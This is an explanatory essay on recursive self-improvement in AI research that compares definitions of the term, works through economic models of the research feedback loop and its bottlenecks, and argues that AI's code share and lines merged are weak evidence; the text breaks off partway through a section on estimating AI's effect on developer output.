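# Recursive self-improvement in AI research: what counts as evidence, and why code share and lines merged are weak measures

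## What recursive self-improvement means and what evidence for it must show

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps develop more capable AI, which then helps more with developing its own successor. The present debate began in June 2026, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude, the company's AI model, now wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, or accepted into its shared codebase. The phrase then "erupted on social media", according to DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI*. Some readers called for drastic measures to prevent a disaster, while others thought that agents that write code on request were still far from agents that run the whole process of improving AI.

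This disagreement is partly about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Two people can accept every fact about how Anthropic works and still differ on whether it qualifies, because they learned the term from different sources.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument for recursive self-improvement before the term existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. That is less certain than he thought, because, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, each improvement may be harder to find than the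 last, and some other necessary input may run short. In either case there may be no explosion, even if machines do all the designing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, developed Good's argument in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which describes a "seed AI", a single program built to improve itself. He thought such a program would most likely become superintelligent extremely fast, and one of his terms for the process was "recursive self-enhancement". Cunningham and colleagues are not certain who first wrote "recursive self-improvement", but they credit Yudkowsky's work of 2001 and 2008 with popularizing it. According to a wiki summary of his December 2008 blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at improving other processes should either level off or run away ("FOOM") when applied to itself, and is extremely unlikely to advance at anything like a human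 pace. Academic computer scientists also took up the subject. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the types of self-improving software and analyses their computational limits.

What AI companies describe in 2026 differs from the seed AI. People and models together write code, run tests and train a new model, which is then used in the same work. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes an "easy" version from a "hard" one. In the easy version, AI becomes so good at research and development that AI researchers replace the human ones and build other, better AI. In the hard version, an AI changes its own design, not only its numerical weights, to create a more efficient version of itself with the same memories and goals. The companies' evidence shows only progress towards the easy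 version, since human researchers are still part of the loop. Yudkowsky's choice between stalling and running away may therefore be a poor guide to the present.

### Three definitions in current use

METR, a research organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, has published an informal note on how different people use the term "recursive self-improvement". Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who also worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write in the note that everyone uses the term for some feedback from what models can do to how models get better, but people differ on how much feedback it takes.

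The loosest definition counts any feedback as recursive self-improvement. The note lists the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, among others, as using this definition. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term in much the same way on his blog, defining it as "when AI systems help train their successors". This definition excludes very little. Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology in human history could count as contributing to its own improvement. Engineers, for example, have used computers to design better computers for decades.

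A stricter definition requires feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage rate of growth itself keeps rising. METR's note names Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, as representative of this view. His article *Lossy self-improvement* lists three conditions. The loop must be closed, with models continually improving themselves and producing further models; each model must bring a bigger improvement than the one before; and the process must continue without losing efficiency. Lambert does not think the present process meets these conditions. He agrees that models have become central to how laboratories build models, but he calls the process "lossy" because he expects friction to cancel much of the gain. He therefore expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential.

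The strictest definition requires full autonomy. *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds, "We are not there yet." Jack Clark, one of its authors, also uses a looser definition. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of usage from Good onwards, quotes him distinguishing this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which laboratories become more productive and the speedup compounds.

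Whether AI development in mid-2026 counts as recursive self-improvement depends on which of these definitions is used. Claude wrote most of Anthropic's new code, Anthropic's researchers said that it made them faster, and people still chose the goals. If any feedback is enough, this is already recursive self-improvement, since a model is helping to build its successor. If the term requires full autonomy, it is not. If the term requires accelerating growth, these facts are not enough to decide, because they don't show whether each new model speeds up progress by more than the previous one did. At about the time OpenAI wrote of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, Anthropic wrote that it was not there yet, but the two statements need not conflict.

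*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-play" conflate fundamentally different ambitions. A model that revises its own draft produces a better answer but stays the same, while a model that trains on data it has generated changes. An agent that carries out AI research may contribute to a different model.

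For this reason, Cunningham and Whitfill decided not to use "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. They ask instead how strong the feedback is, and whether it could keep progress accelerating without growth in staff or computing power. These questions seem more useful, because we could know whether any of the three definitions is met and still have little idea how much better the next model will be or how soon it will arrive.

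### How a frontier model is made, and where AI enters

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Anthropic divides the work of building one into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, says in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that most of this work is a grinding pursuit of small gains, with an occasional search for something entirely new. A team repeats the following cycle many times.

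Research starts with a question, such as whether changing the order of the training data would let a model learn as much with less compute. People still choose most of these questions. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain between Claude and skilled humans in judgement about goals. Ball wrote in early 2026 that models "often fall down altogether" at producing interesting hypotheses and research agendas.

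The next step is writing the code, which includes the change itself, the scripts that launch the tests, and the tools that record the results. AI has progressed furthest at this step. At Anthropic, Claude writes the code while engineers mostly direct and review, and an automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs before the company accepts it.

The next step is to run experiments with and without the change, often on small models. Anthropic says Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out an experiment that someone else has specified well. Ball found models less reliable when the work ran over several days, though he added that they were constantly improving at this.

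The team must then judge whether the gain is real and whether it justifies a larger test. Anthropic calls this kind of judgement research taste and counts it as the area where people keep an advantage for now. It includes knowing which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach is a dead end.

If an idea survives, it may be used in training the full-sized model, which ties up a lot of expensive hardware. Ball and Lambert both observe that people decide who gets computing power through argument and office politics, and neither expects that to be easy to automate. During training, AI is useful for troubleshooting. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix.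 This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally have taken two to three days.

Finally, the company evaluates the new model on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and in real use, and the results lead to new questions. AI acts as a judge at this stage. Anthropic, for instance, used a Claude model to decide whether Claude's coding sessions had succeeded.

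AI therefore contributes to nearly every step of this cycle, but much more to some than to others, and the share of code it writes measures only one step.

### More research output or better research

Suppose a researcher used to run five small experiments a week and now runs forty with AI agents. Her research output has grown, and no doubt includes more code and write-ups as well as more experiments. Whether the research is any better depends on what the forty experiments found.

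Better research means more findings that are true, new and useful to the next model. Suppose an AI agent reports a setting that cuts a small model's error by 2%. The finding is false if the gain vanishes when a researcher repeats the run from a different random starting point. It is true but not new if a colleague established the same thing last year. It is true and new but of no use to the next release if the gain disappears when the company tries the setting on a large model. Forty runs without a finding that passes all three tests may have added nothing, and they have used computing power that another team wanted.

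The last of these failures has a counterpart in practice. Karpathy's autoresearch project lets AI agents work directly on a training program to lower the model's test loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Lambert accepts that agents are useful for this sort of narrow target, but he points to a long-standing gap between a model's measured accuracy and how productive users find it. He says the best researchers make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from lowering one number.

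The quantity of output may still matter a good deal. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs arrive years apart and that most progress comes from incremental work, in which a team scales something up, sees what breaks, fixes it and tries again. If that is right, a laboratory that can try eight times as many things should find more that work. This is a reason to expect better research from more output, but someone still has to check whether the research has improved.

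### Four links that the evidence must establish

Any claim stronger than "AI is involved in making AI" needs evidence for four links: AI does the work, the work adds to research progress, that progress makes the next model more capable, and the more capable model adds more to progress than the last one did. Cunningham and colleagues call the whole circuit the core feedback loop. They measure its strength by how much a one-unit rise in one model's capabilities raises the next generation's.

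The easiest claim to show is that AI does the work. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Spending at that level shows that researchers are using the agents. But spending is an input, and it would be the same if half of the agents' work were discarded.

Showing that AI's work adds to research progress requires knowing what would have happened without it. The usual measure is uplift, which is how many times more a person gets done with AI than without it. With an uplift of two, a person finishes two weeks' work in one. Uplift on one task does not speed up a whole project by the same factor, though. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes at most twice as fast, because the other half still takes as long as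 before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already seen an example of it, when human review became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

There may also be too few discoveries left for all the additional agents to find. Ball starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that individual laboratories gain about 400% a year in algorithmic efficiency (how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability). With ten times as many researchers, most of them automated, that figure might rise to 4,000%, which Ball thinks unlikely. It might only double, or rise to just 480% if people had already been finding most of the worthwhile gains. Because the same number of agents could produce any of these outcomes, that number is not evidence of recursive self-improvement.

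The two most common measures of whether the next model is more capable are the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon, developed by METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. For Claude Opus 4.6 it was about 12 hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into a single score for general capability. Cunningham and colleagues use both as examples and warn that both have flaws. Neither measure shows why a model improved. A company that releases a better model has usually also bought more chips and hired more people since the last one, so the new model's score would have risen to some extent even without help from AI.

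The hardest link to establish is that the more capable model speeds up research more than its predecessor did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models gain 10 points a year on some index when people do all the research, and that the first useful AI model raises the pace to 12. If the next model is better at everything but the pace stays at 12, progress is faster than it was with people alone, but it is no longer accelerating. If later models raise the pace to 15 and then 19, with staff and chips unchanged, the feedback loop is getting stronger. If they raise it to 13 and then 13.5, the pace increases for a time and then levels off, which is roughly what Lambert expects.

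Anthropic believes that acceleration can compound even if Claude never develops good research taste, because each person would spend her time setting directions and steer far more work than before. This is a good reason to expect a pace above 10, but a weaker reason to expect 15 and then 19, because the number of directions one person can usefully set does not grow with each new model. To find out which course a laboratory is on, someone would have to measure how much at least two successive models contributed to comparable research, and allow for the chips and staff the company added in between.

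## Economic models of the feedback loop

Economists modeled feedback in research long before AI could do any of it. In Charles Jones's 1995 model, the pace of discovery depends on how many people do research and how much they have already found. Cunningham and colleagues adapt this model to AI and work out how strong the feedback loop must be for progress to keep speeding up without growth in staff, computing power or any other outside input. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

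### How the loop works

The loop starts when researchers raise algorithmic efficiency, and these gains add up quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms had cut the cost of training a model to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 by 2026.

When a laboratory finds an efficiency gain, it can train a more capable model with the same compute. That model can do more of the laboratory's research. This raises the laboratory's research effort, a single quantity that combines human researchers, AI labour and experimental compute (computing power for trial runs and tests, not for the final training run). With more research effort, the laboratory finds further efficiency gains, and the loop repeats.

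New ideas become harder to find over time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that a laboratory can make only once. In older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more researchers. AI's contribution to research therefore has to grow faster than the difficulty of the next discovery.

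Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of each step as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. Acceleration is self-sustaining if:

> return to research × elasticity of research effort to capability × elasticity of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage gain in efficiency that a laboratory gets from 1% more research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The whole product is the further percentage gain in efficiency that a 1% gain produces after one pass through the loop. If the product is 0.5, a 1% gain leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total approaches 2%. If the product is 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate, and if it is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one.

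### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They assume efficiency has tripled each year. Staff at leading laboratories and the supply of AI chips have also grown about threefold a year, so the ratio is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. The method assumes that progress has been fairly steady and that AI labour faces the same difficulties human labour did.

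Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the elasticity of capability to efficiency. Tripling training compute is associated with a rise of about 7 points on the index. They define capability as the exponential of the index score, which turns this relationship into an elasticity of about 6.5. They also assume that a threefold gain in efficiency raises capability as much as tripling compute does.

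They have almost no evidence on how much capability raises research effort, so they calculate how high that elasticity would have to be to reach the threshold. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. In this model, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

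To check whether the real figure is close to this, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 Anthropic model that scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a more recent company survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about fourfold. A fourfold rise over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point, which is well short of 15%. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining at present, though it seems to be getting stronger.

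Multiplying 1, 0.087 and 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56, so a 1% gain in efficiency would grow to about 2.3% after many rounds of feedback. At that strength, AI could more than double the eventual effect of each human discovery without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also think that the fourfold uplift is "very likely" too high. The staff were judging their own productivity, and the size of self-reported gains is hard to interpret. Even an accurate answer would overstate the rise in research effort, because human labour is only one part of research. If labour accounts for half of research effort and experimental compute stays the same, a fourfold uplift would only double research effort, and the gain would be ln 2 / 16, or about 4% per point. The survey also appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If that model scores higher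 than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is smaller still.

### How easily the answer changes

These corrections all make the loop look weaker, but the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the current value could be much higher. Cunningham and colleagues know roughly where uplift started and ended, but not when it rose. If it stayed at one for the first 8 points and rose fourfold over the last 8, the recent gain is ln 4 / 8, or about 17% per point, and the conclusion reverses. If it instead reached 1.3 at the halfway mark and then climbed to four, the gain is about 3% per point in the first half and 14% in the second, just below the threshold.

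There are good reasons to suspect a late rise in uplift. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models to write code internally had grown 100-fold in six months. But with a threshold of 15%, the rise would also have to be large, about 3.4-fold within the last 8 points. Someone who thinks the true uplift is two should not expect the loop to have reached that threshold.

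The return to research is just as uncertain. Tadepalli collects published estimates, with central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. At 0.83 the threshold rises to about 19% per point, and at 1.89 it falls to about 8%. The table combines these values with different assumptions about uplift. Only the top row is a published result, and the other rows are calculated from these values and assumptions.

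| Return to research | Uplift | Gain in research effort per point | Threshold | Self-sustaining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fourfold over 16 points (Cunningham and colleagues) | 9% | 15% | No |
| 1 | Fourfold, all in the last 8 points | 17% | 15% | Yes |
| 1 | Twofold, all in the last 8 points | 9% | 15% | No |
| 1.89 | Fourfold over 16 points | 9% | 8% | Yes, barely |
| 0.83 | Fourfold, all in the last 8 points | 17% | 19% | No |

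Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the missing elasticity, which does not rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. If a laboratory spends its money well, the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers reflects how much they contribute. Multiplying this share by the value of an index point, measured in extra copies of the AI, gives the elasticity. Older estimates imply that a point is worth 15% to 30% more copies. To reach the 15% threshold, a laboratory would therefore have to spend between about half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers (again, this is arithmetic).

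No laboratory publishes that share, but one estimate is that experiments took 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. Spending on AI labour has surely grown since then, but it would have to become the largest item in the research budget to reach the threshold. That makes claims that the threshold has already been passed hard to believe. However, the value of an index point is uncertain because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

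In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude from the calibration that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are "likely approaching" it. Their group includes the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The way laboratories now use their models suggests that the gains are moving toward the threshold, but no one has measured the gain per point twice, so any estimate of how fast it is rising is a guess.

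Chan and colleagues focus mainly on what happens once AI does all of the research. A gain in efficiency would then produce a proportional increase in the number of AI researchers, so the strength of the loop would depend only on the return to research. They cite central estimates of that return between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stayed that high and nothing else slowed research, they calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. This is compatible with a weak loop today, when a 1% gain in efficiency adds perhaps 0.56% to research effort.

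### What could weaken the loop

The elasticities may change as AI improves. A laboratory could reach the threshold and later fall below it if it runs short of something that AI cannot supply.

#### Experimental compute

If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips for experiments, the researchers might use the existing chips better, by choosing experiments more carefully and learning more from small ones. Or they might produce a long queue of ideas that nobody could test. Economists would call labour and compute substitutes in the first case and complements in the second.

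Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to study whether compute and researchers can replace each other. During that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a laboratory responds by using much more compute per employee, it can evidently replace one with the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, and any value above 1 means that the two are substitutes.

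Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the possibility that experiments must grow along with the models, since a test that was informative for a small model may be much less so for one a thousand times larger. They replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the latest model that a laboratory could run. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. In that case, a software-driven explosion would be possible only if a fixed number of human researchers could already make progress accelerate on their own, which they find fairly implausible.

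The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for an estimate of how laboratories trade experiments against staff. The more optimistic estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements.

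The most important question is whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs in some cases, and that more research might improve the method. If AI turns out to be good at this kind of extrapolation, experimental compute will be much less of a constraint.

#### Training compute and data

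The calibration treats better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable, and they may not be. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, a new algorithm is useful only to a laboratory with enough chips to exploit it, and capability stops improving soon after the number of chips stops growing. However, laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If their supply of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

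Better data may explain much of the apparent progress in algorithms. Filtering out bad text gives a one-time boost, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. This approach also suits AI research, since an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. It is much harder in biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment.

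#### Tasks that only people can do

Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks. Models that treat research effort as a single quantity don't separate these factors. Tadepalli objects that, under such models, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

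He therefore distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of that work it does per unit of compute. (This is efficiency in running a model, while Cunningham and colleagues mean efficiency in training one.) If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the research still has to wait for people to finish theirs. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers does not grow. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a return above 1 on both.

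To estimate the return on capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work that only people could do. After removing the part of this progress that came from more training compute, he puts the return on capability at 3.45, well above 1. He estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both returns are above 1 in 49% of cases, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

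This result is compatible with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues because they ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually become strong enough if recent trends continued. His most useful finding is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Automating more of the research may therefore matter less than making AI researchers cheaper to run. I put less weight on the 3.45, which depends on 96 software and research tasks fairly representing all the work in AI research. His model also leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute.

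#### Gains in narrow capabilities

AI could also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, so it could accelerate in tasks whose results are quick and inexpensive to check, such as programming and parts of mathematics, while progress in medicine or management stayed much the same. Some narrow gains might improve broad capabilities too, for example if a system discovered how to learn from far fewer examples.

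Even within AI research, the gains may be uneven, in which case Amdahl's law limits how far the compute needed for training can fall. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one of them, the total can fall by half at most. Some processes also have a natural limit, such as a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity and so can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then slows until AI can help with the next bottleneck.

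### The economic loop

The analysis so far has held the supply of chips fixed, but a company with a better model can usually earn or raise more money and use it to buy more chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers. The same can happen across an economy, where higher output pays for more investment in computing.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with the research loop. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither could do so alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity (growth without limit in finite time) within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation spreads to new tasks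 fast enough. Because the simulation assumes full automation of software research from the outset, it does not show whether today's partial automation is enough.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for the combined loops, which requires their strengths to add up to more than 1. Their calibration puts the research loop at about 0.56, so the economic loop would have to contribute more than about 0.44. If extra money went only into training compute, each additional point on the Epoch index would have to raise output by about 7%. These requirements for the economic loop are rough arithmetic on their published values, and they have not yet estimated that loop themselves.

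For the economy as a whole, 7% per point is far above anything observed. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. For a single AI company, 7% is much easier to reach, since revenue at such companies has been roughly tripling each year. But some of that growth comes from new customers finding uses for existing models, and much of the money for chips comes from investors betting on future revenue.

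The economic loop is also slower, because new chips and data centres take years to build, while a laboratory can use a better model in its research almost immediately. Local opposition can also block data centres, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

If a company's progress speeds up after it doubles its supply of chips, the economic loop may fully explain the speedup. In that case, revenue from AI products helps fund better AI, which is a real feedback loop but little evidence about whether AI can do research.

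### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold from a different direction. He defines a "recursive reproduction number", which resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. Here it describes how much further improvement each improvement in AI produces. The formula is:

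> reproduction number = χ × a / σ

In this formula, a is how much an increase in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next model. Burtsev divides by σ, the rate at which research becomes harder as AI advances. Suppose one unit of progress could make later research 20% more productive, half of this benefit survives, and research becomes 8% harder. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 20 / 8, or 1.25, so improvements amplify one another. If research becomes 12% harder instead, the number is 0.83 and improvements fade.

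People can remain part of this process. χ may be high if they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently, while a fully autonomous agent has a low χ if its results keep failing tests. χ can also exceed 1 for a group of laboratories when it is below 1 for each of them, because an improvement at one may help the others through publications, shared software or staff who change jobs. A calibration based on a single company would miss these effects between laboratories.

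Burtsev warns that fast progress can occur without self-amplification. In his basic model, more researchers and chips make everything happen sooner, including the point at which the easy ideas run out, but they don't change the reproduction number. Feedback can also speed up progress considerably even if that number never reaches 1. In one such scenario, superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. The dates mean little because Burtsev chose most of the parameter values for illustration, and nobody has measured a, χ or σ directly.

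He also warns that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible, because an improvement has to pass through a whole development cycle before it helps to produce the next one. If a cycle takes six months and the reproduction number is 1.1, an initial gain would take about 3.6 years to double even with unlimited research capacity, according to Burtsev's formula for the fastest possible growth. For much of that time, a laboratory whose progress had become self-amplifying would look like one that had only bought more chips.

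## Counts of code: AI's share and lines merged

Nobody has measured the quantities that these economic models depend on most, but some AI companies publish how much of their code AI writes. These counts are an easily measured proxy for the quantity that matters here, which is how much AI adds to the research behind the next model.

Companies report two main counts. Code share is the fraction of merged code that they attribute to AI. Lines merged is the number of lines they accept into a shared codebase, usually per engineer per day.

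### How the companies count

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The introduction to the same article gives the factor of eight against a different baseline, the years 2021 to 2025. The two versions cannot both be exact, because lines per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025, which puts the 2021 to 2025 average above the 2024 level. If engineers merged twice as much in 2025 as in each earlier year, for example, a factor of eight against 2024 would be 6.7 against the longer period. The 2024 baseline is more useful because it predates coding agents.

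Anthropic's leaders have also said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. That estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production. Anthropic also considers the 80% conservative because its attribution system misses some of the lines Claude wrote. In addition, the lines not attributed to Claude include auto-generated code that no person typed, such as files that an ordinary program produces from a template.

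At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human developers review this code. Google's figure is for "new code" and Anthropic's is for merged lines, so the small gap between them may not be meaningful.

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a poll by the software company Sonar in which respondents estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" 42% of their code in 2025. That figure also includes code that people wrote with AI's help, and it depends on respondents' memory of how much AI contributed.

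### Reading share and volume together

AI's share of code does not show whether a company produces more code. Google's published figure rose from 25% in 2024 to 75%. If its engineers typed the same number of lines throughout, total output tripled. If total output stayed the same, the engineers now type a third as much as they did in 2024.

Anthropic's figures for share and volume can be combined. If an engineer's daily output in 2024 is one unit, output is now eight units, of which Claude wrote at least 80%, or 6.4. That leaves up to 1.6 units not written by Claude, which is up to 60% more than the engineer's entire daily output in 2024.

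The gaps in attribution and the auto-generated code probably explain much of this remainder. Anthropic's engineers mostly direct and review, and one employee said in 2026 that it had been about five months since they last wrote any code themselves, so engineers are unlikely to be typing 60% more than they used to. If an engineer now types half a unit, for instance, the other 1.1 units came from Claude or from ordinary programs, and Claude's true share could be as high as 94%. The calculation is rough because the eightfold figure describes a typical engineer and the share describes the whole company.

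AI can write a large share of code while raising developers' output only slightly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions in more than 30 million code changes by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this level of use had raised developers' online code contributions by only 3.6%.

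*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where AI's share became even larger than at Anthropic. The study counted pull requests, the bundles of code changes that developers submit for review. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, up from almost none. The number of pull requests per developer roughly doubled, from 21 to 44 a month, so the number without AI fell from about 21 to about 4. If developers had kept up their own work and added AI's on top, a 90% share would have meant ten times the output. Most of the rise in share therefore came from AI taking over work that people had been doing.

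AI's share of code also cannot exceed 100%. Once AI writes 95% of a company's code, the next model can raise the share by at most five percentage points, even if it is far better than the last one. Near the limit, the share cannot show whether each model helps more than its predecessor.

### What the extra lines contain

Lines merged has no upper limit, but the number of lines in a change is a weak measure of its value. Fixing the debugging flag that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, for instance, might have taken one changed line, while a script that draws a chart nobody opens could take hundreds. An engineer who deletes a thousand lines of duplicated code improves the codebase but may add nothing to the count.

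Activity on GitHub, where most of the world's software is built, gives some idea of how easy it has become to produce large amounts of code. Anthropic notes that developers recorded about one billion code changes there in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. At that pace, the yearly total would be about 14 times higher, but few people would say that the world's software is improving 14 times as fast.

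AI may also use more lines to do the same job. An engineer who needs to read a settings file might call a colleague's existing function in one line, while a model that overlooks the function may write forty lines to replace it. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-authored pull request had 66 lines, compared with 41 for other pull requests. After adjusting for developer and month, they found that AI-authored pull requests were still about 56% longer. Some of that extra length may be real work, because developers also used AI to build more new features, and line counts can't distinguish that work from unnecessary code.

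People also take on some work only because code now takes less effort to produce. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so Claude did not save the company four years of labour. The benefit was fewer errors, which may be worth a lot or a little. Companies tend to do their most valuable projects first and move on to less valuable ones as code becomes easier to produce. The eighth unit of code is therefore probably worth less than the first, even if every line works.

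### What would have happened without AI

Anthropic compares an engineer in 2026 with an engineer in 2024. This comparison does not isolate AI's effect, because since 2024 the company may have started more new projects, which need a lot of new code, or changed how it divides up work.

He and colleagues had enough data to try to separate AI's effect from such changes. Their records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. By April 2026, developers were submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, so the company appeared to have met its goal.

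They then compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and removed the change seen over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 36 after adopting AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.8 and the colleagues' by a factor of 1.2, so the method attributes a factor of 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5 to AI.

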